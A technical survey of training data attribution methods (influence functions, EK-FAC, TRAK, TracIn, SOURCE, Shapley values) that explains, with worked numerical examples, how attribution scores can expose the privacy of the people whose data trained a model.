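# Training data attribution and the privacy of the people who supplied the data

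## What attribution measures and what contributors may want hidden

Training data attribution estimates how much each training document, or group of documents, affected a machine-learning model's behaviour. It usually gives each document an attribution score, a number that estimates its effect on either a single answer or the model's overall performance. One reason to want these scores is to pay contributors, the people and organisations whose data went into training, whether or not they agreed to it.

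Attribution scores reveal information about contributors as well as about the model. If a developer publishes a list with a high score for a patient's memoir, readers learn that the developer trained on that memoir. Even without the scores, someone with access only to the model can sometimes work out what was in its training data. What the model already reveals and what publishing attribution results adds therefore need to be assessed separately.

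### The leave-one-out effect

A training set is the collection of documents from which a model learns. During training, a program computes a loss for each document, a number that is larger the worse the model predicts the document. The program also computes a gradient, a list with one entry for each of the model's adjustable numbers (its parameters). Each entry gives how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that parameter increased slightly. The program adjusts the parameters in many small steps against the gradient to reduce the average loss.

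A simple example shows how this works. The training set is 2, 4, 4 and 10, and the model outputs a single number, which is its only parameter. The loss for each training number is its squared distance from the output. The average loss is lowest when the output is the mean, 5. At 5, the gradients of the four losses are 6, 2, 2 and −10. The 10 pulls the output up, and the other three numbers pull it down by the same total amount.

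The leave-one-out effect of a document is the change in a model's behaviour after retraining without it. If the documents are the numbers 2, 4, 4 and 10, and the model outputs their mean, it outputs 5. Without the 10, the mean is 3.33, so the effect of the 10 is 3.33 − 5 = −1.67. Dropping the 2 instead gives 6, an effect of +1, and dropping either 4 gives 5.33, an effect of +0.33. The 10 has the largest effect because it lies furthest from the rest.

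The minus sign means that the output fell when the 10 were removed, so they had been raising it. Papers differ on the sign convention. *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation* (Fu, Wang and Chandrasekaran, 2026) subtracts in the opposite order, taking the loss of the full model minus the loss of the model without the document. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that in most of the literature a positive score means that the document reinforces the behaviour being studied.

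The definition stays the same for neural networks, but the measurement is much harder. Two training runs on identical data produce different models because the starting parameters and the order of the documents are random. One document's effect is often smaller than that variation. Averaging over many runs gives what *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) calls the expected leave-one-out score. On a small network, *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) reports a correlation near zero between predicted and measured effects when training noise dominates, and good agreement once the averages cover a very large number of runs. This averaging takes a lot of computation. To test 50 documents on GPT2-small, an early and small language model, *LoRIF* (2026) used 2,550 training runs, with one model trained on the full data and 50 on reduced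 data for each of 50 random starting points.

Nobody can retrain a model without each document in turn when the training set is web-scale, so practical methods estimate the effect of leaving a document out. Influence functions use gradients to approximate this leave-one-out effect without retraining. Shapley values measure a slightly different quantity, which is a document's marginal contribution averaged over all the orders in which documents could be added to the training set.

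The example of the four numbers (2, 4, 4 and 10) also shows the privacy problem. If n numbers have mean m, removing the number x changes the mean by (m − x)/(n − 1). Anyone who knows the output (5), the count (4) and the effect of removing x (−1.67) can solve for x and recover the 10. The output and count alone wouldn't be enough, because infinitely many sets of four numbers have a mean of 5, so this leak comes from the attribution result. Someone who already knew the other three numbers could recover the 10 from the output without attribution, and in that case the leak comes from the model. Real models are harder to invert, but they can leak data in both ways too.

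### Three uses, and who must see the result

Researchers, commercial attribution companies and collective-management organisations (which license works and collect fees for many rights holders at once) have called for paying authors in proportion to their works' influence on AI outputs. *Attribution-Based Compensation Is Incentive-Incompatible for LLMs* (Keating, Torp and Smith, 2026) lists these calls and criticises them, arguing that under the main proposals a company could keep the value of authors' works while shifting attribution, and so payment, towards copyright-free data.

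Compensation concerns a contributor more than a document. For AI-generated music, *What's a Credit Worth?* (2026) proposes paying each creator a fixed licence fee plus royalties proportional to a score for the creator's whole catalogue. Only the payer and the creator strictly need to see that score. There is still a reason for wider disclosure, because a creator who sees only their own score cannot check it against anyone else's share.

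Auditing involves an outsider, such as a regulator, a court, a hired examiner, or a rights holder who suspects that a developer used their work. The audit may concern one document, everything by one contributor, or a whole dataset. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (Wührl, Ruckdeschel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes attribution for a specific output, which identifies the source behind a claim, from attribution at the level of datasets, where it may be enough to acknowledge that a dataset went into the model. Developers have reasons to resist both kinds. *Training Data Attribution*, a report from research done in June 2024 for the Future of Life Foundation, lists the competitive value of data curation, legal exposure over how companies collected the data, and privacy or proprietary obligations. To address these concerns, it suggests that companies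 allow attribution only for certain training examples, or return the source but withhold the exact text. Of the three uses, auditing could reveal the most that the recipient doesn't already know.

That gap nearly disappears in debugging, where the developer already holds the data and wants to know which part of it caused a bad output. Sometimes the developer needs to find individual documents. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) traces harmful or false answers to training examples so that developers can remove those examples. Often it is enough to identify a group of documents. *DebugLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to tag its responses with the dataset responsible. The developer can then make the model refuse requests that draw on that dataset, without changing its parameters.

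Debugging scores can still reveal private information when the developer keeps them inside the company. If the developer uses them to choose which data to keep, they affect the next model. *Curation Leaks* (2026), a study of pipelines that select training data by score, found that private information leaked at every step: from the scores, the selected set, and the final model.

### What a contributor may want hidden

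A contributor may want to hide that anyone used their data, who they are, what the data contains, how unusual it is, or how much it earned. They may want to hide only some of these. A novelist, for example, may not mind people knowing that a developer trained on their published book, but may care a good deal about keeping the royalties private.

Revealing that someone's data was used can be harmless. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats* (2026) points out that membership reveals nothing new when a dataset covers everyone in a country, as a census does. The same review describes two ways membership can expose people. Confirming that someone's record is in a medical dataset may reveal a diagnosis. If the dataset comes from a sensitive context, such as an addiction treatment programme, being in it is revealing even if the record has no sensitive field. The review questions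 whether real attacks often meet the conditions for serious harm. That doubt seems reasonable for ordinary web text, but it is less reassuring for a model fine-tuned on one clinic's notes.

Removing names from data does not guarantee anonymity. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, describe how matching "anonymized" medical data with public voter records identified the governor of Massachusetts, and how matching released film histories with the Internet Movie Database identified Netflix subscribers. A list of attribution scores without names has the same weakness if it shows the documents, or enough about them to match them with other records.

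Subtracting one aggregate answer from another can reveal a person's data. Dwork and Roth describe a "differencing attack" on a medical database that includes a Mr. X. One query asks how many people in the database have the sickle cell trait, and a second asks how many people not named X have it. Each answer covers many people, but the difference between them shows whether Mr. X has the trait. A leave-one-out effect is the same kind of difference, already computed for the reader by the developer.

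Fu and colleagues warn that large or distinctive scores may also mark a record as atypical. This is more serious because *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) found that the examples at highest risk of exposure are those that strongly shape the model's parameters but that the model still fits poorly. In the four-number set, the 10 meets both conditions, with the largest effect and a loss of 25, compared with 9, 1 and 1 for the others. If scores on real models track the same kind of influence, the contributors with the most to gain from attribution are also the easiest to expose.

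Earnings are the least discussed of the five. Wührl and colleagues sketch a writing assistant that logs each use of an author's work and the resulting payment. The publisher sees the same log and can use it to decide which authors to sign. They present this as a benefit, but it would not benefit an author whose log shows little use.

Some contributors want credit or payment rather than secrecy. Wührl and colleagues note that academics may be willing to let a model use their texts for free, but that their main "currency" is citation. A writer who wants a reputation for expertise needs credit under their own name, and a fiction writer may accept training only in return for money. Wührl and colleagues conclude that no single solution is possible or desirable for all cases. Contributors could each choose what to disclose, but some people's disclosures can reveal what others wanted hidden. Once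 the contributors of the 2 and the two 4s publish their numbers, the model's output of 5 exposes the fourth contributor, who chose to stay silent.

### Membership inference

Membership inference means deciding whether a given document was in a model's training set. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, define it as a game. A challenger trains a model on a random sample of data, then flips a coin to decide whether to pick an example from the training set or draw a fresh one from the same source. An adversary who can query the model receives the example and guesses whether it came from the training set. The simplest strategy is to guess that it did if the model's loss on it is low, because training lowers the loss on training examples. In the four-number case, the loss on the 10 is 25 if the 10 was in the training set and 44.4 if it was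 not.

Most such tests give each candidate a number, and the tester labels every candidate above some threshold a member. The AUC (area under the curve) summarises performance over all thresholds. It is the chance that the test gives a random member a higher number than a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

Average accuracy can mislead. Carlini and colleagues imagine one attack that identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random for the rest, and another that is right 50.05% of the time for everyone. Both have the same average accuracy, but the first seriously harms a few people's privacy while the second is useless. In a real case, the average instead overstated the threat. Against an image classifier, the loss test was 60% accurate overall but only 48% accurate on the 1% of images it rated most likely to be in the training data.

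The better measure for privacy is the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, which is the share of members the test flags when its threshold is strict enough to flag only, say, 1% of non-members. Carlini and colleagues recommend a false-positive rate of 0.1% or lower. Even a strict test can produce weak evidence if members are scarce. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 candidate documents were in the training set, and a test flags 5% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. It flags 50 members and 990 non-members, so only about one in twenty flagged documents was in the training set.

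### Differential privacy

Membership inference measures the leak that a particular attack finds. Differential privacy limits in advance what any attack could find. Let M be a randomised procedure that takes a dataset and releases something, whether a statistic, a model or a list of scores. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set O of possible outputs,

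Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ.

Under (ε, δ)-differential privacy, adding or removing one person's record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. Smaller ε means stronger privacy. The factor is about 1.11 at ε = 0.1, 2.72 at ε = 1, and nearly 3,000 at ε = 8, which is almost no guarantee in the worst case.

The formula directly limits the success of membership inference. If O is the set of outputs that lead an attacker to declare "member", the attacker's true-positive rate is at most e^ε times the false-positive rate, plus δ. With ε = 1 and δ negligible, an attacker who wrongly labels 1% of non-members as members can correctly identify at most about 2.7% of members.

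Publishing an exact mean fails the test for any ε if δ is small. The probability that the output is 5 is one with the 10 in the set and zero without it, and no finite multiple of zero equals one. Differentially private procedures therefore add enough random noise to blur the difference that one record makes.

The guarantee does not hide what a dataset shows about people in general. If a study finds that smoking causes cancer, a smoker's insurance premium may rise, but Dwork and Roth do not count this as a breach, since it would have happened whether or not that smoker was in the study. The guarantee also covers only one record at a time. If a contributor has 100 documents in the training set, the factor for removing them all can grow to e^(100ε), unless the developer treats them all as a single record.

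*TPDP 2024 Talk Notes* (2024), from a workshop on differential privacy, observes that attribution, membership inference and differential privacy all compare a world with a given record to a world without it, and that the fields had little overlap in people or techniques. The aims of attribution and differential privacy also conflict, because attribution is meant to measure the difference between the two worlds that differential privacy is meant to make too small to detect.

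### Who receives the scores

How much a score exposes depends on who gets it. Fu and colleagues distinguish central release, in which one analyst or the public receives the scores of all documents, from per-record release, in which each contributor receives only the score of their own document. *Threshold KNN-Shapley* (2023), an earlier proposal for private data valuation, raises concerns about per-record release.

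A contributor already knows their own document, so the protection has to cover everyone else's data, which the score can also leak. Suppose the contributor of the 10 receives the effect, −1.67, and knows that there were four numbers. They can then use the formula for the mean to work out the model's output, 5, and the mean of the other three numbers, 3.33. This reveals nothing new if the output was already public, but if it was secret, the contributor has learned something about the other three. With only two contributors, each would learn the other's exact number.

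Fu and colleagues caution that a guarantee for per-record release generally does not cover publishing the whole list of scores. Per-record release also depends on the person asking for a score being the contributor. A hospital can check this for a private medical record, but a stranger could copy a public blog post, submit it and see its score.

No one can disclose a document's exact leave-one-out effect, if it is nonzero, without also disclosing that the document was in the training set. A document outside the set has an effect of exactly zero, because there is nothing to remove. A nonzero estimate does not prove membership by itself, because a gradient formula returns a score for any text, including text the developer never used. For unused text, the score only estimates the effect the text would have had if it had been used in training.

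## Attribution from gradients

Estimating the leave-one-out effect from gradients takes less computation than retraining. When training ends, the documents' pulls on the parameters cancel out, as they do at 5 in the four-number set. A developer can use the strength of one document's pull, and how firmly the whole training set holds the parameters in place, to estimate where the parameters would settle without that document.

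### The influence function

Influence functions turn this idea into a formula. They come from robust statistics, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017. Deng and colleagues derive the formula as follows.

Let θ stand for the parameters, ℓ(z; θ) for the loss on document z, and L(θ) for the average loss over all n documents. Training ends at the parameters θ̂ that make L as small as possible. Now give z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises L(θ) + ε ℓ(z; θ) instead. The minimum moves to a new point θ(ε), where the total gradient is zero:

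∇L(θ(ε)) + ε ∇ℓ(z; θ(ε)) = 0.

Differentiating with respect to ε, at ε = 0, shows how fast the minimum moves:

H (dθ/dε) + ∇ℓ(z; θ̂) = 0, and so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ̂).

Here H is the Hessian, the second derivative of the average loss, which measures how sharply the loss curves around θ̂. Each document has weight 1/n in the average, so removing z means setting ε = −1/n. If the minimum keeps moving at the same rate all the way there, the parameters shift by (1/n) H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ̂). The last step is to multiply by the gradient of the behaviour f under study, such as the loss on a particular answer:

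f(θ̂ without z) − f(θ̂) ≈ (1/n) ∇f(θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ̂).

The product of two gradients means multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results.

In the four-number set (2, 4, 4 and 10), f is the output, so its gradient is 1. The loss on a number x is (x − θ)², whose second derivative is 2 for every x, so H = 2. The gradient of the loss on the 10 is −10. The formula predicts a shift of (1/4) × (1/2) × (−10) = −1.25, but retraining without the 10 gives −1.67.

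The estimate is too small because H still includes the curvature of the removed number's loss. The four losses have a total curvature of 8, which gives −10/8 = −1.25. Without the 10, the remaining three losses have a total curvature of 6, which gives the right answer, −10/6 ≈ −1.67. Statisticians call this second calculation a Newton step. It is exact here because the loss is quadratic. With other losses it is also an approximation, but usually a better one than the first calculation.

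A Newton step needs a new inverse for every document removed. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) uses a shortcut that works for simpler models such as logistic regression. It divides the influence estimate by 1 − h, where h, the leverage, is the document's share of the curvature. For the 10, h is 2/8, so the rescaled estimate is −1.25/0.75 = −1.67.

All four numbers have the same leverage, so the plain formula shrinks every effect by a quarter and leaves each contributor's share unchanged. Leverage matters more when a model has at least as many parameters as documents, because it can then be large and uneven, and the plain formula understates the effects of some documents more than others.

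Adding up scores creates another error when a contributor supplied several documents. Suppose one person supplied both the 2 and the 10. Removing both lowers the mean from 5 to 4, an effect of −1. Their influence scores add up to 0.75 − 1.25 = −0.5, and their rescaled scores to 1 − 1.67 = −0.67. Both sums are wrong because each score covers the removal of one number while the other stays. A Newton step for the pair gives the correct −1. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025) reports the same pattern in logistic regression, where Newton steps are more accurate than both kinds of summed score, and the gap widens as the removed group grows.

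### The Hessian and damping

The four-number model has one parameter, so its Hessian is a single number. With p parameters, the Hessian is a p × p table. Each entry measures how fast the loss gradient for one parameter changes as another parameter moves. Multiplying a document's pull by the inverse of this table gives how far the pull moves the parameters. The same pull moves them farther where the loss curves less.

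The inverse Hessian magnifies gradients in directions where the loss is nearly flat. Suppose a document's gradient has size 1 in each of two directions, one with curvature 10 and the other with curvature 0.001. The inverse Hessian turns the first into a shift of 0.1 and the second into a shift of 1,000. Neural networks have many nearly flat directions. In a small network that Fu and colleagues trained to read handwritten digits, most of the Hessian's eigenvalues (its curvatures along independent directions) lay between −0.01 and 0.01. If any eigenvalue is exactly zero, the Hessian has no inverse, and a negative eigenvalue reverses the predicted shift in its direction.

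The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant λ to every eigenvalue before inverting. With λ = 0.1, the two shifts in the example become 0.099 and 9.9. The scores depend on λ, and there is rarely a ground truth to tune it against. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) sets λ to a tenth of the average eigenvalue in each part of the model.

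Damping helps with negative curvature only if λ is larger than the magnitude of the most negative eigenvalue. Most recent work therefore replaces the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix, which averages the products of gradient entries and never has negative eigenvalues. The true Fisher uses gradients for next tokens (words or pieces of words) sampled from the model's predictions, while the empirical Fisher uses gradients for the tokens that come next in the training text. Heo and colleagues use the true version, and *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, uses the empirical one. Both versions take the contributors' documents as input.

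Developers also often stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, so the first step of the derivation doesn't hold. According to Deng and colleagues, a 2022 analysis by Juhan Bae and others found that influence functions in neural networks track a restricted version of the leave-one-out effect, in which the model's predictions must stay close to the original ones.

### Factoring the curvature

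The Hessian's size is the next obstacle. GPT-2 has 124 million parameters, so its Hessian would have about 15 quadrillion entries and take up 31 petabytes at two bytes each. Koh and Liang avoided building the Hessian by approximating the product H⁻¹∇f through many small multiplications, but this calculation must be repeated for each query. In 2023, Roger Grosse and colleagues applied eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (EK-FAC) to large language models. This method does most of its computation only once.

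EK-FAC ignores interactions between layers, which leaves one smaller curvature table per layer. A layer multiplies a list of inputs by a grid of weights to produce outputs, and the gradient for each weight is its input times the gradient of the loss with respect to its output. The layer's curvature is therefore an average of products of inputs and output gradients. EK-FAC averages the two separately, in one table A for the inputs and another table S for the output gradients, and treats the product of A and S as the curvature. This would be exact if inputs and output gradients were independent, but they are not quite. A layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 16 million weights and a curvature table of 256 trillion entries, while A and S together have only 32 million.

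The eigenvalue correction recovers some of the lost accuracy by using real gradients to estimate the curvature along each direction, though the directions still come from A and S. In the procedure that *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) describes, the program applies the inverse by rotating a layer's gradient into these directions, dividing each coordinate by its damped curvature, and rotating the result back. It estimates the curvature once and reuses it for every pair of training document and query.

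Researchers differ in how much of the model and the data they include. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) fits EK-FAC to only some of the model's MLP layers, which process each token separately. Heo and colleagues include attention layers, which pass information between tokens, but fit the curvature for their larger models on 10,000 conversations. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* fits the curvature on all 2,442,181 training items, so each item's score depends a little on every other item.

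### Storing smaller gradients

Once the developer has computed the curvature, the gradients themselves require the most computation or storage. One document's gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, so it takes up 16 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters. The developer can either recompute the gradients for every query, which requires another pass through the training data, or store them, which would take 16 petabytes for a million documents. Grosse and colleagues reduced the work by scoring only documents that shared keywords with the query, but they noted that this can miss documents with a more abstract connection to it.

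TRAK, which Sung Min Park and colleagues introduced in 2023, shrinks the gradients by random projection. It multiplies each one by a fixed random matrix and keeps the resulting list of a few thousand to tens of thousands of numbers. Such projections roughly preserve the products between gradients, which are what the score needs. Let φᵢ be the shortened gradient of the model's output on document i, let Φ be the table of all of these, and let pᵢ be the probability that the model gives to the correct answer for document i. The score is then

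φ_testᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φᵢ (1 − pᵢ).

ΦᵀΦ replaces the Hessian and sums contributions from every document. The factor 1 − pᵢ gives a low score to any document the model already predicts confidently. TRAK also averages over several trained models to reduce noise. One project that used TRAK to select training data stored 16,384 numbers per document for each of four models, or about 131 kilobytes per document at two bytes per number. A later variant, TrackStar, scales every gradient to the same length and has run on a model with 8 billion parameters.

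The random matrix needed to project a full gradient is enormous. LoGra, from 2024, avoids this by using the layer structure again and projecting the inputs and the output gradients separately. Reducing each side of the 4,000-by-4,000 layer to 64 numbers leaves 4,096 numbers per document. The two projection matrices have 512,000 entries in total, while a single matrix for the layer's whole gradient would need 65 billion.

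Heo and colleagues go further and store one bit per number. They split the inverse curvature into two equal factors and apply one to the training gradient and the other to the query gradient, so the influence score is a plain product of the two results. Within each part of the model, they keep the 262,144 directions with the largest curvature and find the 2,048 combinations of these that best preserve the training gradients. They store only a sign for each combination and one average size for the whole list. They keep the query at full precision.

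For a model with 32 billion parameters, this cuts storage per document from 62.4 gigabytes to 115.6 kilobytes, a factor of about 540,000. The matrices that all documents share take up another 481 gigabytes. Processing one document takes 0.247 seconds on an Nvidia B200, a data-centre chip, so a million documents would take just under three days on one chip and fill 116 gigabytes. A billion documents would fill 116 terabytes and take nearly eight years on one chip, or just under three days on a thousand. On GPT-2, the one-bit scores predicted retraining results better than rival methods that used 16 times the storage. At 32 billion parameters, retraining would have taken too much compute, so the scores were checked only for agreement with uncompressed EK-FAC.

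Training already computes these gradients and then discards them. *Traceprop* (Nautival, 2026) compresses and saves each document's gradient during training, together with the curvature statistics. The tests used LoRA fine-tuning, which trains small added matrices and leaves the rest of the model fixed. Saving the gradients added 2.6% to training time for a 1-billion-parameter model and 11.3% for a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The fastest configuration of LogIX, an existing tool based on LoGra, added 10.7% and 27.0%. The added time is small enough that a developer could save gradients routinely, but would have to decide to do so before training starts.

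### Following the training run

An influence function uses only the finished model. Other methods follow what each document did during training. The best known is TracIn, which Garima Pruthi and colleagues published in 2020. When a training program takes a step on document z with learning rate η, it moves the parameters by −η∇ℓ(z; θ). To a first approximation, the loss on a test document z′ then falls by η times the product of the two documents' gradients. Adding this up over every step would be expensive, so the practical version uses a few saved copies of the model, called checkpoints:

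TracIn(z, z′) = Σ_c η_c ∇ℓ(z′; θ_c)ᵀ ∇ℓ(z; θ_c),

where θ_c is the model at checkpoint c and η_c the learning rate at that point.

Suppose the test number is 6, the learning rate is 0.1, and the output is 3 partway through training on the four numbers. The gradients are −14 for the training number 10 and −6 for the test number, so this checkpoint contributes 0.1 × (−6) × (−14) = 8.4. A step on the 10 would move the output to 4.4 and cut the test loss from 9 to 2.56, a fall of 6.44. The estimate is too high because the test loss gets less steep as the output approaches 6. A second checkpoint, where the output is 5, contributes 2, for a total of 10.4.

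TracIn does not use a Hessian. In the common form that Fu and colleagues use to compare methods, the identity matrix replaces the inverse curvature. TracIn therefore measures how much a document helped during training, while an influence function estimates what the finished model would lose without that document. The two can differ a lot if the model would have learned the same thing from other documents.

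Each extra checkpoint adds another set of gradients to compute, but the dot product of two gradients can be computed without the full gradients. For a single token, a layer's dot product equals the dot product of the two lists of inputs times the dot product of the two lists of output gradients. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows when storing these lists for every token in a document takes less space than storing the full gradient. For the 4,000-by-4,000 layer, the lists take less space if the document is shorter than 2,000 tokens.

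The formula also assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with optimisers such as AdamW. These rescale each parameter's step using a running record of past gradients. A 2026 method, AdamW-influence, includes this rescaling.

Another group of methods, proposed by Satoshi Hara and colleagues in 2019, estimates the leave-one-out effect by tracking the gap between the real training run and a hypothetical run without the document. The runs separate at the step that uses the document, and each later step multiplies the gap by 1 − η × curvature, where η is the learning rate. In the four-number set, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 2, the gap shrinks to 80% at each step, and 11% remains after ten steps. Along a flat direction, where the curvature is zero, the gap doesn't shrink. A document used early in training can therefore have a lasting effect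 in some directions and almost none in others.

Tracking every step of a long run is impractical. SOURCE, which Bae and colleagues published in 2024, divides the run into a few segments and treats the curvature H and the document's gradient g as constant within each. A segment of K steps then contributes

(1/n) (I − e^(−ηKH)) H⁻¹ g,

where I is the identity matrix. Each later segment shrinks this by its own factor of e^(−ηKH). For the 10, with g fixed at −10, a segment of ten steps gives −1.08, and a very long one gives −1.25, the same as the influence function. In nearly flat directions the formula reduces to ηKg/n, a multiple of the gradient as in TracIn, so it doesn't blow up as an undamped inverse Hessian would. SOURCE gets its curvature from EK-FAC, fitted separately for each segment.

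### Working backwards from the output

The influence formula is symmetric, so researchers can also estimate a document's effect on an output by training the model on the output and measuring how the loss on the document changes. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) take ten small training steps that make a generated text more likely and, from the same starting point, ten that make it less likely. They then measure the loss of both altered models on every training document and rank the documents by the size of the difference.

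This avoids storing a gradient for each document, but every query requires two passes through the raw training text. Because the score is an absolute difference, it doesn't show whether a document made the output more or less likely, which would be a serious drawback for payments. The tests used GPT-2-type models trained on at most 230 million tokens.

### Current libraries

Developers no longer have to write these methods from scratch. Kronfluence is a common choice for EK-FAC, and both *From Reweighting to Rewriting* and Heo and colleagues use it. It computes full gradients but doesn't keep them for later queries. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a library from the research group EleutherAI that stores gradients on disk and runs across several machines. The library includes the first open-source versions of SOURCE, TrackStar and MAGIC, a 2025 method that differentiates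 through the whole training run.

Liu and colleagues' library, dattri-LLM, has run EK-FAC on a 110-billion-parameter model using four H200 chips. On average, it was 3.2 times as fast as the quickest competing library. Those speed tests scored only 512 passages of 512 tokens each. They show that a very large model can now fit into memory during attribution, but scoring its full training set would take far more computation.

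### What the developer keeps, and whose data affects a score

The methods differ in what the developer must keep after training and in whether a curvature term makes one contributor's score depend on other people's data.

| Method | What the developer keeps | Curvature term from other people's data? |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function with EK-FAC | Final model, curvature tables, and either raw documents or their gradients | Yes |
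| TRAK | One or more trained models, the random projections, and a short list of numbers per document for each model | Yes, through ΦᵀΦ |
| LoGra and one-bit projection | Final model, shared matrices, and a compressed gradient per document | Yes |
| TracIn | Checkpoints, learning rates, and either raw documents or their gradients at each checkpoint | No |
| SOURCE | Checkpoints from each segment, learning rates, curvature tables, and raw documents or their gradients | Yes, for each segment |
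| Bidirectional optimisation | Final model, raw documents, and one curvature value per parameter | Yes |

A developer who stores a document's gradient can delete the raw text and still score the document's influence, so deleting a contributor's text doesn't remove all trace of it. The compressed gradient remains until the developer deletes it too, and the curvature tables still reflect the document until the developer refits them without it.

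Every method in the table depends on other people's data because all of the training documents shaped the model. The curvature term adds a second dependence. Suppose a model predicts y as θ times x, with squared error as its loss. Ann supplies the pair x = 1, y = 3, and Ben supplies x = 1, y = 1, so training settles at θ = 2. Ann's gradient is −2 and the total curvature is 4, which gives her pair an influence score of −0.5 on θ. Cara then adds x = 3, y = 6. The model already predicts this pair exactly, so θ stays at 2, but the total curvature rises from 4 to 22 and Ann's score shrinks to −0.09. Ann's true leave-one-out effect also shrinks, from −1 to −0.1, because Cara's pair now helps keep θ near 2.

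Cara's data does not change the trained model, so the model reveals nothing about her. But someone who knows Ann's and Ben's pairs, and that at most one other person contributed, can work out from Ann's new score that there was a third pair and that its x was 3 or −3. A TracIn score from the final checkpoint alone would be the same with or without Cara's data. Anyone with the checkpoints, the learning rates and the two documents can calculate a TracIn score without the developer's help, so the score gives that person no new information.

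## Attribution from subsets of the data and from matching text

An influence function estimates how the model would change if only one document were removed from the training set. If two people supply the same recipe, removing either copy changes almost nothing, so both copies get scores near zero, even if the model could not describe the dish if both were removed. Shapley values avoid this by also measuring what a document adds to smaller training sets, including sets that lack the other copy.

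### The Shapley value

The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed this value in 1953 as a way for a group to divide what its members earn together. *What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) and *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (Jia, Dao and colleagues, 2019) applied it to training data, with payment to contributors as one possible use.

Let U(S) be the usefulness of a training set S, such as the accuracy of a model trained on it. Adding document z to S changes the usefulness by U(S ∪ {z}) − U(S), which is the marginal contribution of z to S. With n documents in all, the Shapley value of z is

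φ(z) = (1/n) Σ_{k=0}^{n−1} (n−1 choose k)⁻¹ Σ_{|S|=k} [U(S ∪ {z}) − U(S)],

where S runs over every set of k documents that leaves out z. The formula averages the marginal contributions to sets of each size, then averages over the sizes. The result equals the average marginal contribution of z over all orders in which the documents could arrive.

No other formula satisfies all four of these axioms:

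- Null player: a document that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- Symmetry: two documents that add the same amount to every set get the same value.
- Linearity: if U is the sum of two measures, such as the scores on two test questions, a document's value is the sum of its values for each measure.
- Efficiency: the values of all the documents add up to the usefulness of the whole training set, minus the usefulness of having no data.

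Suppose A and A′ are identical documents and B is different. Having one or both copies of A is worth 6. B adds 3 to any set, so the full set is worth 9. The table shows how much value each document adds in each of the six orders in which the documents can be added.

| Order | A adds | A′ adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, A′, B | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| A, B, A′ | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| A′, A, B | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| A′, B, A | 0 | 6 | 3 |
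| B, A, A′ | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| B, A′, A | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Leave-one-out scores each item by the value lost when it alone is removed. A and A′ each score 0, because the other copy remains, and B scores 3. A developer who paid by these scores would pay out only 3 of the 9, all of it to B's contributor. The people who supplied A and A′ would get nothing, even though the model would lose 6 if both withdrew. Paying by Shapley value would distribute the full 9, with the 6 split between the people who supplied the two copies.

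Contributors can still game Shapley values. If A's contributor submits a second copy under another name, there are three copies worth 2 each. That contributor collects 4 instead of 3, and the contributor of A′ drops from 3 to 2. A payment scheme would have to detect duplicates first, or pay each verified person for all of their documents as a unit.

Shapley values have also done better than leave-one-out at finding bad data. Ghorbani and Zou added mislabelled examples to three datasets, each with its own model, and inspected the lowest-valued examples first. Shapley values found the errors soonest in all three. Leave-one-out did reasonably well on one model, but on the other two it was about as good as inspecting at random.

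### Avoiding the full calculation

Computing an exact Shapley value requires measuring the usefulness of every subset of the documents, and n documents have 2ⁿ subsets. Twenty documents would require training just over a million models, and 60 would require more than a billion billion.

Ghorbani and Zou's solution is to sample random orders of the documents. For each order, their program adds the documents one at a time, retrains after each addition and records the change in performance. It then averages each document's changes over many orders. To save time, it stops retraining once performance is close to that of the full training set, and gives the remaining documents zero for that order. In the order A′, B, A, for example, performance already reaches 9 after the first two documents, so the program can give A zero without training another model. Even so, one order of a million documents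 could take hundreds of thousands of training runs.

Treating each contributor as a single unit reduces the work and suits payment better. Ghorbani and Zou did this with disease-prediction data from 22 British health centres. For colon cancer, the Nottingham centre had a clearly negative Shapley value, meaning its data made predictions worse. Older people are generally more likely to get colon cancer, but the Nottingham records showed no significant age difference between patients with and without a diagnosis. Anyone who pays by Shapley value has to decide what to do about such a contributor, who may have supplied accurate records in good faith.

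Data Banzhaf, which Jiachen Wang and Ruoxi Jia proposed in 2023, takes its weights from the Banzhaf index, a measure of voting power. It gives every subset equal weight, while the Shapley value gives every subset size equal weight. With equal weights for subsets, a program can train models on random subsets and score each document by how much more useful, on average, the subsets with it are than those without it. This makes the sampling more efficient, because every trained model helps to estimate every document's score. The method still requires retraining, though, as Fu and colleagues note.

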